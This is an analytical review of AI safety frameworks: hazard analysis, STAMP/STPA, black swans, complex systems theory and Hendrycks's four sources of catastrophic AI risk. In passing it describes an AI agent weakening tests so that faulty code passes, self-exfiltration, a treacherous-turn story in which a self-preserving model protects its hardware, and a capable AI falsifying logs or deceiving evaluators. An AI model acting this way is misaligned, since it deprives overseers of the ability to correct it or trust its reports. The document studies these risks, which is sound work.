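Both points depend on which event is in the centre, as the textbook acknowledges for bow ties in general. If the event is that an AI starts gaming its proxy, detection comes after it and limits the damage. If the event is human extinction, zeshen is correct that the right-hand side is empty. The remedy is to put an earlier event in the centre, such as an AI agent copying itself out of its developer's computers, and to ask what could still stop the agent. zeshen's own version of the diagram has an off-switch on the right. But choosing an earlier event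 only helps if there is enough time between it and the point of no return. A treacherous turn would leave very little, so safety would depend almost entirely on prevention.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Faulty code reaches the company's customers only if the agent writes it, it passes the tests *and* a reviewer approves it. It might pass the tests because the agent weakened them *or* because nobody had written a test for that fault. The reviewer might approve it because they are overworked *or* because they trust the agent's explanation. These causes combine into four routes to the accident, and preventing the agent from changing the tests closes two of them. Hendrycks thinks decision trees are often more useful for AI because they allow broader questions, such as whether any one group is accountable for a system.

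### What these models miss

According to the textbook, safety engineers largely regard chain-of-events accident models as too simple and outdated. These models are still in everyday use, since zeshen recognised those in the course as common in engineering. Hendrycks objects that they all assume a chain of events leading from a root cause to an accident, and he gives three reasons why this assumption fails for systems made up of many people and machines.

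An accident can happen even when every part works as intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs registered their unfolding as a landing, and the software then switched off the engines, as it was designed to do on landing. An effect can also reinforce its own cause. A program that ranks advertisements by clicks will put popular ones at the top, where their position gets them more clicks. Sometimes the underlying conditions matter more than any single event. If guests at a crowded party keep spilling their drinks, a larger room will help more than asking the clumsy ones to be careful.

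Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that if accidents have many indirect causes, it is a mistake to demand that every safety project show a direct link to a particular failure. Improving a company's safety culture or making safety features cheaper may do as much good as directly linked work. This argument supports including systemic safety among the pillars, but it also makes it harder to say what does not count as safety research, because almost anything might help indirectly.

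### Accidents as failures of control

The textbook's alternatives are about whole organisations. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people manage them. Other researchers disagree and point to "high reliability organisations" such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which have few accidents. They attribute this to habits like studying near misses and letting any employee raise an alarm.

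The 2021 paper had cited some of the same organisations to argue for anomaly detection. But operators in these organisations usually understand their technology almost completely, and it has hardly changed for decades. AI developers have neither advantage, so they could still adopt the organisations' habits but shouldn't count on the same results.

Two other models describe how safety declines gradually. In Rasmussen's risk management framework, six levels share responsibility for safety, from government down to the work itself, and outside pressure can slowly push an organisation past its safety limits. Dekker's "drift into failure" emphasises small decisions that each seem harmless. In the coding example, the company might let the agent skip review for minor changes, then for urgent ones, then for most of them.

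MIT professor Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation has to keep the level below within safe limits, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate somewhere. An analyst asks who enforces each limit, how enforcement could decay, what operators need to know about the system, and what pressures they are under.

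The course taught STAMP, but zeshen complained that it applied the model nowhere else and that the model's relevance was hard to see when there had been no large AI accidents to investigate. The first complaint still holds for the textbook chapter, which explains STAMP in general terms without working through an AI system. The second is mistaken, because engineers can use STAMP's companion method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), at the design stage, before any accident has happened.

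Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA on a case very like the coding example: an AI agent that writes code inside a leading AI company. They set aside fault trees, bow ties and failure modes and effects analysis because these look for failing parts. Their analysis follows the usual four steps:

1. They named the losses to avoid, such as losing human control of the company's code, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the agent can actually do.
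2. They drew the control structure. A safety team oversees the agent, engineers direct it, and the agent changes the code. Commands go down and information comes back up.
3. They looked for commands that could be unsafe if someone gave them wrongly, too late or not at all. For instance, the safety team might shut the agent down only after it has done harm.
4. They asked how that could come about. The approval procedure might take too long, or a warning might sit in a queue.

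Nothing has broken in either of these last two cases. An analyst who thought of a late shutdown could include it in a fault tree, but STPA leads the analyst to ask about the timing of every command.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method for studying everyday variation and found a way that safeguards can weaken together. The same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Over months, staff may grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but each weakens the safeguards, so several of them end up missing the same problems. This is the shared cause from the Swiss cheese calculation, and it can arise without any fault in the AI model.

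Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they identified possible problems but did not confirm that any company has them. They also declined to rank the dangers because they lacked data. Their method for everyday variation assumes that nobody is trying to get around the safeguards, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades them.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) built a more general checklist. An analyst uses it to go through each part of a simple control system, including its sensors and delays, and consider how AI could make that part fail. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not fully address groups of agents or systems that improve themselves, and they left open whether the approach would work for AI at least as capable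 as people.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on loss of control that borrows the title of Leveson's book, gives one reason for doubt. Its author worked on such risks at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. In most control structures, the system being controlled can't interfere with the controllers above it, but a capable AI could falsify the logs its developer relies on, lobby the regulator or mislead the public. The essay still describes the approach as useful, because a diagram of the control structure shows which links an AI might attack and which ones people should strengthen.

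### Tail events and black swans

The course's third lecture on hazard analysis was about black swans. Tail events are rare and have a very large impact, and black swans are tail events that most people couldn't predict. A huge earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people expect one eventually. Hendrycks counts COVID-19 as a black swan, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years, so his definition includes some events that specialists foresaw.

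The 2021 paper dealt with black swan events under robustness, with unusual stop signs as its main example. The course covered them under both robustness and hazard analysis. zeshen couldn't tell the lecture on black swan robustness from the one on adversarial robustness, and didn't find the black swan examples especially severe. The textbook chapter treats these events mainly as a problem for people who estimate risks, and its examples include an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or wipes a bank's records. Training an image classifier on distorted pictures may help it recognize unusual stop signs, but it doesn't help people estimate how likely those disasters are.

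Whether tail events occur depends on the distribution. Human height has thin tails, and the tallest tenth of a group accounts for only slightly more than a tenth of its total height. Music revenue has a long tail, with 1% of artists earning about 77% of it. Averages are unreliable when the tail is long. Suppose a thousand incidents cause an average of 4 units of harm each. One more incident that causes 10,000 units raises the average to 14 but hardly changes the median, and a risk estimate made the day before would have been far too low.

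Small errors in a probability can matter just as much. In the textbook's example, a gambler wins $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $10,000 in the other. On average, the gambler gains $4.99 per bet. If the true chance of losing is three in 1,000, the gambler instead loses $15.05 on average. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a fifth of a percentage point, so a cost-benefit calculation that depends on it could come out positive or negative.

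Testing gives only limited assurance that a system is safe. To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses, one needs about 3,000 tests that resemble real use, all without failure. Nobody can run such tests for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

Hendrycks concludes that waiting for more evidence is often a mistake. More observations improve an estimate under thin tails, and little can go wrong in the meantime. Under long tails, however, most new observations are of ordinary events and reveal little about extreme ones. He compares this to a turkey that is treated well every day, which seems to confirm that the farmer means well, until the day it is slaughtered. When precautions work, people may think they were unnecessary because nothing happened.

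Hendrycks recommends ways to turn some unknown dangers into known ones. An organisation can ask a "red team" to look for ways to sabotage or misuse its system, rehearse its response to imagined disasters, and study how near misses might have ended worse. For the dangers that remain, he would shift the burden of proof so that developers need evidence of safety, just as a person can refuse to play Russian roulette without evidence that the gun is loaded. He admits that such evidence may be impossible to find where black swans are possible. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid almost any new AI system, but he doesn't go that far. He advises developers to avoid deploying new systems widely too early, to give systems no more power than they need, and to let only vetted people use the most powerful ones.

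## Complex systems theory

Hendrycks's objections to chain-of-events accident models come from complex systems theory, which studies systems whose many parts interact so much that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. The 2021 paper has no section on the theory. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote a blog post about it in 2022, and *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has a 41-page chapter on it.

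### The Pragmatic AI Safety sequence

The post, "Complex Systems for AI Safety", is the third of five in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence describing a research approach meant to complement existing ones. The approach has three pillars of its own. Safety researchers should work in the ways that have made the ML community good at solving technical problems, and avoid making models more capable in the name of safety. They should also take a "sociotechnical systems view", which holds that preventing catastrophes requires better incentives, safety culture and protocols as well as technical work.

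In much of the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside treated the AI research community as a complex system and considered how to steer it. They thought that most leading researchers had little sympathy for safety and that money wouldn't change their minds, since some of the most famous had kept university jobs when companies would have paid them more. They suggested that interesting, well-defined problems might be more persuasive.

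The textbook chapter keeps the theory but replaces the advice on winning over researchers with a general introduction to complex systems and two worked examples. One example covers the organisations that develop AI, and the other covers political advocacy.

### Reductionism and its limits

Reductionists explain a system through its parts. In the mechanistic approach, they study each part and trace how it acts on the next, as with the pedals, chain and wheels of a bicycle. In the statistical approach, they average over parts that are too numerous to track. For example, the average motion of the roughly $10^{23}$ particles of gas in a box gives the temperature and pressure.

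The parts of an ant colony, a brain or an economy don't act in a fixed sequence, and they depend on one another too much for simple averages to describe them well. A hundred army ants on the ground walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands form a colony that can hunt and build bridges. Hendrycks therefore defines a complex system as one whose many interconnected components together show emergent features, which are features of the whole that nobody can, in practice, derive by analysing the components in isolation.

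The words "in practice" are important because, Hendrycks concludes, complexity is a matter of degree and depends partly on how well people understand a system. For example, physicists once regarded superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, as complex, but it became simple once they took pairs of electrons as the basic unit.

This leaves more room for reductionism than the 2022 post did. One commenter on that post objected that people do analyse systems with feedback by breaking them down, as in models of epidemics. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that one can often analyse a complex system through its subsystems, provided one also considers how they fit together.

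### The seven hallmarks

The post lists four signs that deep learning systems are complex. The textbook lists seven hallmarks of complexity and applies each to neural networks and social systems.

| Hallmark | In neural networks | In social systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence: the whole has features that no part has | Larger language models can do three-digit arithmetic | A company's safety culture |
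| Feedback and nonlinearity: effects are out of proportion to causes | A little noise makes a classifier confidently wrong | Early funding brings results, which bring more funding |
| Self-organisation: order arises without a central plan | Nobody assigns jobs to neurons before training | Researchers choose their own questions |
| Self-organised criticality: the system tends towards tipping points | Accuracy jumps after a long period without progress | A campaign achieves little for years, then suddenly succeeds |
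| Distributed functionality: many parts share each task | Many neurons help to represent one concept | A campaign survives when members leave |
| Scalable structure: properties follow a power of the system's size | Prediction error falls as a power of model size and data | Crime grows faster than a city's population |
| Adaptive behaviour: the system adjusts to new conditions | A model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt | Companies change strategy when regulations change |

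The evidence is better for some of these than for others. Scaling is supported by measurements. Within a country, crime grows as the 1.15 power of a city's population, so a city twice as large has about 2.2 times as much crime. The evidence for criticality in neural networks is weak. In the textbook's example, a network's accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for $10^5$ training steps and reached almost 100% by $10^6$. This single sudden change doesn't show that networks keep returning to tipping points.

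Feedback can also make a system unpredictable even when its rule is simple. The textbook's example is the logistic map, a model of an animal population:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n).$$

Here $x_n$ is the population as a share of the largest its environment can support, and $r$ is its rate of growth. A small population grows because food is plentiful, and a large one shrinks because food runs out. Above $r \approx 3.57$ the model becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting population grow into large ones. With $r = 3.8$, populations that start at 40% and 40.1% of the maximum reach about 33% and 82% after twelve steps.

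### A dispute about emergence

Emergence is central to the definition, and complexity scientists dispute how well it applies to language models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

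Part of this jump may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^3$, so the three scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The third model is also more than thirteen times the size of the second, so the improvement in per-digit accuracy looks fairly gradual. Some researchers question how far this explanation applies to other abilities.

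Krakauer and colleagues object more fundamentally that a jump in test scores doesn't show that emergence has occurred inside a model. In their field, a system shows emergence when a shorter description of the whole predicts its behaviour without most of the detail, as fluid dynamics does for water without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict and control, because people can use the shorter description to work out what to adjust.

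Hendrycks has since made a similar argument about how to study neural networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott advised against spending heavily on explaining models neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit. They pointed out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, so single components may reveal little. They recommended representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to alter a model's behaviour.

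They also argued that a model whose parameters fill terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that a shortened one leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The same objection applies to their own method, since a pattern labelled "honesty" is also a short summary of a very large model. Besides, many mechanistic researchers already look for features that involve large numbers of neurons, not just single ones.

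### What the theory changes in practice

The first change is in what counts as useful work. As Hendrycks and Mazeika argued about accidents, indirect causes matter even when nobody can trace them to a particular outcome. For example, nobody can prove that smoking caused one person's cancer, but not smoking is still a good way to avoid cancer. In the post, the indirect causes of AI accidents include pressure to deliver quickly, the size of safety teams and their share of computing power, and "alarm fatigue" from too many false warnings. Hendrycks and Woodside emphasize safety culture most, which Nancy Leveson considers the most important factor to fix.

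Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that the comparison with smoking is imperfect. Researchers established the link to cancer by studying many smokers, but nobody can compare many worlds with and without an AI catastrophe. They would rely instead on factors that have mattered in other dangerous industries. They also warned that research with only an indirect connection to catastrophe can gradually lose that connection entirely.

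They wanted the field to spread its effort, as investors do. A commenter replied that investors give up some expected return for less variance, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should minimise its probability. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't affect another argument in the post. Suppose safety requires both a technical method and a developer willing to use it, and that the chance of achieving each equals the share of effort it gets. If a share $x$ goes to the method, the chance of success is $x(1-x)$, which is a quarter when effort is split evenly and zero when it all goes to either one.

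Safety also becomes a property of the whole system. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment and robustness can't establish safety on their own because they are properties of the model, which is only one component. They cite the 2021 paper among works that, in their view, wrongly treat AI as too novel for traditional safety concepts. This is unfair, since the paper took lessons from nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, but most of the research problems it lists do concern the model.

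Kroll and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks about how surprising disasters are. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the faulty seals before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but the organisation didn't act on the danger. They think this is typical. If so, developers may gain more from acting on the hazards their own staff have already noticed than from searching for unknown ones. (They also reject the focus on existential risk that motivates much of Hendrycks's work.)

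Finally, the theory changes what a solution to AI safety would look like. The textbook distinguishes puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A puzzle, such as a sudoku, has one right answer. A problem, such as a faulty car, may take some investigation but is clearly solved once the car runs. A wicked problem, such as climate change, has no agreed explanation and no point at which anyone can declare it solved, and each attempt at a solution carries some risk. Hendrycks considers AI safety a wicked problem, though parts of it, such as finding a backdoor that researchers have planted, still have checkable answers.

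### How a driving ban increased pollution

In 1989 the government of Mexico City tried to reduce traffic and air pollution by banning each car from the roads on certain days, according to the last digit of its number plate. Emissions fell at first, but then rose above their original level. People had bought extra cars so that they could drive every day, and these were often older and dirtier.

Suppose a family drives five days a week and its car emits one unit of pollution a day. The ban removes one of those days, so the family's weekly emissions fall from five units to four. If it then buys an old car that emits two units a day and drives it on the banned day, the total rises to six. If more than half of families do this, the ban makes the air worse, even if nobody drives more than before. If the city responded by banning cars on a second day, still more families would have a reason to buy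 a second car.

In the textbook's terms, the city's stable state was the amount of driving that people wanted to do, and their response to the ban was a "restoring force" that brought driving back to that level. Hendrycks recommends changing the stable state. The Netherlands built cycle paths that made driving less attractive, and by 2018 people there made about 27% of their trips by bicycle. Similarly, Hendrycks would reduce the competition that leads AI developers to cut corners, instead of only correcting one product after another.

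He admits that his accounts of stable states are largely speculative. The successes he lists also support indirect methods less than one might expect. The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox through vaccination and the containment of outbreaks, and governments protected the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that damaged it. These efforts took years of international cooperation, but they targeted known causes directly.

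### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 paper and the head of the lab where Hendrycks did his doctorate, developed the theory into an argument about control in a 2023 essay. He credited Hendrycks as an early proponent of the approach. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex adaptive systems have many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another.
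2. Such systems show emergence, so their failures don't trace back to single parts, and feedback, so they may resist an intervention or react out of proportion to it.
3. The usual tools of engineering, namely reliability, modularity and redundancy, either don't remove these difficulties or are infeasible.
4. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
5. Deep neural networks are therefore hard to control, and traditional engineering alone won't make them safe.

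Steinhardt considered the objection that neurons in a network, unlike the parts of an economy or an ecosystem, are not agents with aims of their own, so the fourth premise may not apply to them. He replied that groups of neurons might still come to act like agents. He thinks a compulsion does this in a human brain when it leads the person to rationalise it and resist treatment. Networks also belong to larger systems that contain agents, such as users who try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. He accepted that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but expected them to appear.

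Some of his advice is unusual in engineering. Doctors avoid low doses of antibiotics because surviving bacteria can evolve resistance. By analogy, he would not train a model under careless human evaluators first and better ones later, since the model could learn to fool the first group and then get better at deception as the evaluators improved. If oversight were good from the start, a model would need a large leap to deceive its evaluators, which training is less likely to produce. He also suggested training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, using a variety of models that could check one another, and not building some systems at all.

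### Replies to Steinhardt

A LessWrong commenter rejected the essay's core claims. The commenter first objected that the argument is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, which already makes it hard to control. This objection applies to the textbook, whose definition includes what people can't derive in practice, but not to Steinhardt's first premise, which doesn't involve difficulty.

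The commenter's next and stronger point is that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single attempt at control, such as a city that builds a motorway and attracts more traffic. Governments can try again and learn from each failure. The commenter also noticed that Steinhardt dismissed modularity because the branches of the US government have extended their powers, without asking how much worse things would be if the branches had never been separate.

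Two of the commenter's other points are weaker. The commenter took Steinhardt's disclosure that GPT-4 wrote some of the essay's examples as evidence that such models are easy to control, but writing examples on request is a poor test of control. The commenter also argued that losing control of complex systems matters less than conflict, because deliberate killing has caused far more deaths than accidents. But wars can themselves arise from complex systems that nobody controls, and the First World War is one of the textbook's examples.

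In *How to tame a complex system*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford disputes the wider claim that people can't master complex systems because they can't predict them. Nobody controls the weather, but irrigation, sturdy buildings and early warnings have made people far safer from it. Engineers can build a levee without predicting the next flood, as long as they know how high floods get. Fast feedback can also replace prediction. The plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic, but control systems can hold it in place by correcting it many times a second.

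These examples show that the step from "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable" needs more support than Steinhardt gave it. But a levee works because people have records of past floods, and such records don't exist for a new technology with a long tail of disasters. Fast feedback works only if the controller is quicker than the system, and people are slower than AI.

### Systems more intelligent than their overseers

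A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that the theory would apply to an AI more intelligent than people. The commenter argued that systems theory developed around systems that humans built for humans, that its advice to learn from failures is no use if the first failure kills everyone, and that it puts a more capable controller above a less capable system. A reader of Steinhardt's essay raised a similar objection, that the high-quality oversight he recommends doesn't exist once a model is far more capable than its overseers.

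Complex systems theory covers systems that nobody built, such as ant colonies, ecosystems and brains, as well as those that people built. The managers in a control structure such as STAMP needn't be more intelligent than what they control. For example, a regulator can restrain a company whose engineers know much more than it does.

Still, the theory's warnings apply to AI better than its remedies do. Bacteria evade antibiotics without any intelligence, and ordinary drivers got around the ban in Mexico City, so a more intelligent system should evade controls more easily. But trial and error, one of the remedies, works only if people survive their errors and notice them. The textbook advises making small systems safe and enlarging them cautiously, which gives people more chances to learn before the stakes are highest, but Hendrycks warns that a larger system may behave in new ways. He suggests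 using some AIs to oversee others, which he admits has its own risks.

One reader of Steinhardt's essay proposed an alternative in which researchers would find modules inside a network, work out what each does, test them separately, and then apply something like STAMP to the network. The reader acknowledged that this would require much better interpretability than currently exists. The proposal also depends on the kind of research that Hendrycks and Hiscott advise against prioritising.

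### Predictions beyond the four pillars

The 2022 post took seven lessons mostly from *The Systems Bible*, John Gall's book of maxims about how systems fail, and the textbook condenses them into five. Hendrycks and Woodside called complex systems a predictive model because such maxims had anticipated ideas in AI safety. For example, "intrasystem goals come first" resembles the later worry that a trained model might develop goals its designers did not intend. But the maxims are broad enough to fit many outcomes, and finding a match afterwards is easier than predicting one.

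The 2021 paper already contained some of the lessons, since it discussed subgoals that replace the original goal under alignment, and new abilities in larger models under monitoring. The theory adds more when several systems interact. Suppose one AI agent can read confidential files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read the files. Each passes a test for leaks, but together they can leak the files. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden goal alone, can reach it by combining their capabilities. Designing each agent better can't remove the problem. But a reductionist who listed the combinations could still find the danger here, so the proof supports testing whole systems more than it supports giving up on analysis.

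The theory also predicts problems with human oversight, which the 2021 version of monitoring relied on. People make mistakes, and some decisions will have to be made too quickly for anyone to approve them. Safeguards can also change the behaviour they were meant to restrain. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies this last point to laws that sort AI systems into fixed risk categories, arguing that an intervention reorganises a complex system instead of simply reducing its risk.

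The textbook's most distinctive prediction is that companies may become increasingly dependent on AI. If a company lets AI make some decisions because it is faster, the pace of work rises and people in neighbouring jobs can no longer keep up, which gives the company a reason to automate those jobs as well. When something goes wrong, only other AIs may be quick enough to deal with it. Each step can make sense on its own, and every model can be robust and do what its owner wants, yet the process may become very hard to reverse. Hendrycks doesn't estimate how likely this is. One sign of it would be a rising cost of returning tasks to people, even in companies whose AI systems have never failed.

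## Sorting AI risks by their source

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduced a classification that divides the risks into four groups by source: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* opened with this classification the following year. It places growing dependence on AI, which has no obvious place among the four pillars, under competition between companies.

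The three authors wrote mostly for researchers who run experiments on AI, but they meant this paper for a wide audience and used pictures, stories and a simplified style. That probably explains the new arrangement. Researchers can use the pillars to decide what to work on, but a newcomer will first want to know what could go wrong and who might cause it.

The textbook's first chapter reuses most of the paper, including its stories. Hendrycks removed the practical suggestions and the "positive vision" that followed each source of risk, though the chapter still has sentences introducing some of the missing suggestions. The description of rogue AIs also became milder in places. In the paper's abstract, they were agents "far more intelligent than humans". In the chapter's online summary, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks describes systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks",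 which is already true of systems in use.

### The four sources

Malicious use is the use of AI to cause devastation on a large scale. In the paper's story, a biotechnology company gives approved researchers access to a model that helps design cures, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has tried for years to make a deadly virus finally succeeds with the leaked model, and the virus infects millions of people before anyone detects it.

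The category also includes governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power. This makes the remedies hard to combine, because restricting powerful AI to a few trusted groups reduces the risk of terrorism but increases the risk of tyranny.

In an AI race, competition pushes countries or companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it, although the result is in nobody's interest. In the story illustrating this risk, military leaders fear a new kind of surprise attack and let AI systems retaliate without human approval. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to do so. A system then mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided to ignore a false warning of American missiles, but nobody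 in the story has time to make such a decision.

Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them. In an illustrative story, a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against misuse won't be good enough for its next model. The other executives reply that competitors do much less, and persuade the officer to approve the plan. A hacker then uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help and changes little else. The officer resigns but can't speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

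Hendrycks and his co-authors separated this source from the race because organisations have disasters even when competition is weak. The space race had largely died down by the time of the Challenger disaster, and the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant without competitors. The Challenger example is less clear because Hendrycks and his co-authors blame a culture of keeping up the pace of launches, but it does show that such pressure can come from inside an organisation.

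Rogue AIs are systems that people can't steer and that pursue goals against human interests. The last story is about a treacherous turn. A company keeps training a model until it passes every safety test, but the training fails to remove a goal of self-preservation. Once people depend on the model so much that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it protects its hardware and starts to pursue harmful goals. Hendrycks and colleagues considered rogue AIs a more technical and more speculative source of risk than the others, and the only one unique to AI.

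### Yampolskiy's causes

The paper matches the four sources to four kinds of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the race is "environmental/structural", organisational risks are accidental and rogue AIs are internal. For this it cites a 2015 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently) and by stage (before or after deployment).

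Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped the stages and changed the meaning of two causes. By "environment", Yampolskiy meant freak events, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory or people extracting an AI from an alien signal. He had no category for competition, whereas the 2023 paper names failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy was most worried about people who build malevolent AI on purpose.

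The meaning of the internal cause changed too. For Yampolskiy it meant that a system had modified itself, and he classed badly chosen goals as mistakes by the designers. The newer scheme puts proxy gaming under rogue AIs, so its examples of rogue AIs include a healthcare program that judged which patients needed extra care by how much their care had cost. More money had been spent on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, so the program identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have. "By mistake" describes this case better, because the designers chose a poor measure and the program never escaped their control.

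*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, also used Yampolskiy's grid as the starting point for its classification of causes.

### Sources, pillars and chapters

The four pillars sort research by how it addresses a hazard, while the newer scheme sorts risks by who or what causes them. A fire department could similarly group its work into prevention, alarms and fireproof walls, or group fires by cause, such as arson, carelessness and faulty wiring. An alarm is useful however the fire started. Likewise, research under one pillar can help against risks from several sources, and addressing one source can require research under several pillars.

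Much of the pillars' research reappears in the 2023 paper's suggestions, grouped under different sources of risk. The table lists some of this research beside the chapters that Hendrycks assigns to each source in the textbook's introduction.

| Source | Cause | Textbook chapter | Research suggested in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Governance | Anomaly detectors that attackers can't easily evade |
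| AI race | Environmental or structural | Collective Action Problems | AI for cyberdefence |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Safety Engineering | No single area, but at least 30% of a company's research scientists working on safety |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Single-Agent Safety | Proxies that are harder to game, honesty, transparency, and the removal of hidden functions |

Hendrycks calls the match between sources and chapters loose and "imperfect", because many of the book's risks and ideas are relevant to several sources. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a post announcing the book and an online course, repeats the match and the caveat. At the end of the first chapter, Hendrycks gives a slightly different version, which adds the chapter on complex systems to organisational risks. He also says there that the values people build into AI can reduce or worsen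 many of the risks, so the chapter on beneficial AI belongs to no single source.

The match is least accurate for the pillars themselves, which make up the chapter on single-agent safety. That chapter is matched with rogue AIs, but it also covers attacks on models and planted backdoors, which need a human attacker. In the 2023 paper, the same kinds of research were also defences against misuse and cyberwarfare.

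### A reversed reward

An accident at OpenAI shows how differently the two schemes treat the same event. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text with a positive tone. In simplified form, the training was supposed to maximise

$$r - \beta D,$$

where $r$ is the reward for a positive tone, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from natural language, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for doing so.

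While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would have given $-r + \beta D$, which rewards the model for abandoning natural language and would usually produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the two reversals cancelled out for that term. The model therefore maximised

$$-r - \beta D$$

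and produced fluent text that was as negative as possible. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it generated hateful and sexually explicit text overnight and nobody stopped it.

They classify this as an organisational risk, which seems right, because nobody meant any harm, they mention no pressure from competitors, and the model did what its training rewarded. Under the pillars, it is mainly an alignment problem, because the model was optimising the wrong objective. The programmers had reversed the measure, and the model didn't find a loophole in it, so this isn't proxy gaming. It is also a monitoring problem, because training continued after the output had gone wrong.

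The two classifications suggest different remedies. Someone who sees the accident as organisational might ask who was responsible for stopping the training and whether the company had a plan for such an incident. Someone working on monitoring might build a detector for sudden changes in the text. A company would need both, because an alarm at night only helps if someone is on duty to respond.

The same change can also be made deliberately. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Yampolskiy imagined hackers reversing the sign in a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tried to cause as many cases as possible.

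The three reversals are mathematically similar but do not all have the same source. The OpenAI accident is an organisational risk, while the hackers' attack is malicious use, as a weapon-maker's use of the drug system would be. The pillars separate the two malicious cases. Cyberdefence, which is part of systemic safety, might stop the hackers, but almost nothing under the pillars would stop a weapon-maker who had full control of the drug system, because the system would be doing what its user wanted.

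The pillars make it easy to overlook people who deliberately misuse AI. A dictator could use a reliable, obedient AI to watch an entire population, and making the AI more reliable would only help him. Sorting risks by source draws attention to such people and to measures outside ML research, such as restricting access to dangerous models and making developers legally liable for harm.

But sorting by source can make a technical problem look like somebody's fault. One of the main examples of robustness in 2021 was a driving system that fails to recognise an unusual stop sign. Of the four sources, this could plausibly fit only under organisational risk, although a careful company could have the same accident. Sorting by source also separates problems that may need the same research. An engineer who wants to detect strange behaviour in a model needn't know at first whether an attacker, a bug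 or the model's own goals caused it.

### Overlapping categories

The four sources can overlap, and Hendrycks and his co-authors include a section in their paper on how they interact. For example, a race might lead a company to spend less on information security, so that one of its models leaks to someone who wants to cause harm. Most of their stories also mix sources. The bioterrorism story depends on a leak as well as on the extremists. The story about weak safety culture includes competitors who do even less about safety, and it ends with terrorists.

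Some risks are hard to place even when they have only one apparent cause. The textbook's discussion of malicious use includes a well-meaning research team that releases a biological model to save lives. It also includes ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed to "destroy humanity" a month after the release of GPT-4. ChaosGPT was too weak to do much, but a more capable version would be a rogue AI by the book's definition. People might also become dependent on AI because it is convenient, even without an AI race.

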